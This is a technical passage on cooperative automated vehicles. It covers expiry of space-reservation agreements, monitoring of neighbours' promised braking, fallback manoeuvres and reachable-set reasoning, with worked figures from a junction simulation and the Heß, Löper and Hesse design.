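**Expiry.** An agreement should end without anyone having to send a message, since that message could get lost too. The simplest way is to set an end time in the request. By then, the subject vehicle must have finished its manoeuvre or still have a way out that doesn't rely on the agreement. If a neighbour keeps a space clear for 6 seconds and the lane change takes 4, the vehicle has to begin within the first 2 seconds or ask again. Heß, Löper and Hesse instead shrink the reserved space with each new observation to the part that the requesting vehicle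 could still reach, without setting an explicit end time. If that vehicle hangs back, the neighbour gradually regains the space.

The subject vehicle should compare what the neighbour does with what it promised. In the junction simulation by Kerner and colleagues, the cooperating vehicle had to brake at 0.56 m/s². If that vehicle holds its speed instead, and the subject vehicle can measure that speed to within 0.5 m/s, the promised and actual speeds have to differ by 1 m/s before the subject vehicle can be certain that the neighbour isn't braking as promised. This takes 1.8 seconds, compared with half a second for a promise to brake at 2 m/s². The subject vehicle therefore has to make requests for gentle braking earlier.

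If monitoring shows that the neighbour isn't cooperating, the subject vehicle needs a fallback plan. The safest one avoids the neighbour's full worst-case set, as though there had been no agreement. At a junction this usually means stopping before the priority road, as the subject vehicle would if its request had been refused.

Heß, Löper and Hesse allow more than this. After a promise, the subject vehicle removes the reserved space $A$ from the neighbour's set,

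$$\mathcal Y_{\text{agreed}}=\mathcal Y\setminus A,$$

and its emergency manoeuvre may end inside $A$. The way out itself then depends on the promise, so the promise has to hold under all circumstances. Before a neighbour sends one, its supervising program checks that its own emergency manoeuvre stays out of $A$, and records the reservation. If its planner then fails, the neighbour carries out an emergency manoeuvre that still keeps the space clear.

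This is a much stronger commitment than a driver pressing a button to accept, but it still depends on each car moving as its mathematical model predicts. The preliminary error limits for that model came from five runs of a double lane change at 10 m/s, while the emergency manoeuvres were meant for driving at 10 to 20 m/s. The paper describes a design being developed for a demonstration with two real cars and does not report the demonstration itself.

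### Does a permanent fallback cancel the gain from cooperation?

One could object that a vehicle gains nothing from help if it must always be able to manage without it. A fallback that works even when a neighbour does not act as agreed seems to require the same gap the vehicle would have needed without asking for help.

The objection is incomplete because cooperation changes the neighbour's actual position and speed. A worst-case set starts from the latest measurement, so once the neighbour has slowed down and dropped back, its set starts farther away and grows from a lower speed, whatever it does next. The subject vehicle does not have to give up its fallback until the gap has opened.

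In the junction simulation, the cooperating vehicle brakes for 6.6 seconds and gains about 21 metres of usable gap. If the subject vehicle approaches at 30 km/h and can brake at 4 m/s², it can still stop before the junction until about 1 second before the merge. By then the cooperating vehicle has been braking for 5.6 seconds and has opened about 16 of the 21 metres. The subject vehicle can therefore check roughly three quarters of the gain with its own sensors before it commits.

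Only the last quarter depends on the other vehicle cooperating as promised. If it stopped cooperating at that moment and accelerated at 2 m/s² for the final second, its headway at the merge would be about 1.6 seconds instead of the planned 2.4. This would be unpleasant, but its driver would still have time to react to the car in front. A stricter worst-case planner that required 34 metres of clear road behind the merging vehicle would not merge even if the other vehicle cooperated, because the planned gap is only about 16 metres. To merge, it would have to assume a more alert driver or take account of how slowly the traffic is moving.

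The objection holds for gaps that never become large enough for a fallback that doesn't depend on the neighbours. Heß, Löper and Hesse describe a vehicle changing lanes between two others, where it can use the tighter gap only if one of them promises to keep the reserved space clear. Requiring a fallback that ignores the promise would rule out this manoeuvre however long the vehicle waited. The vehicles must therefore give up either the manoeuvre or their independence from each other. Relying on the promise seems defensible if the neighbour is an automated car whose own emergency manoeuvre would keep the reserved space clear. If the neighbour is a human driver who has agreed to slow down, the subject vehicle should wait for a larger gap.
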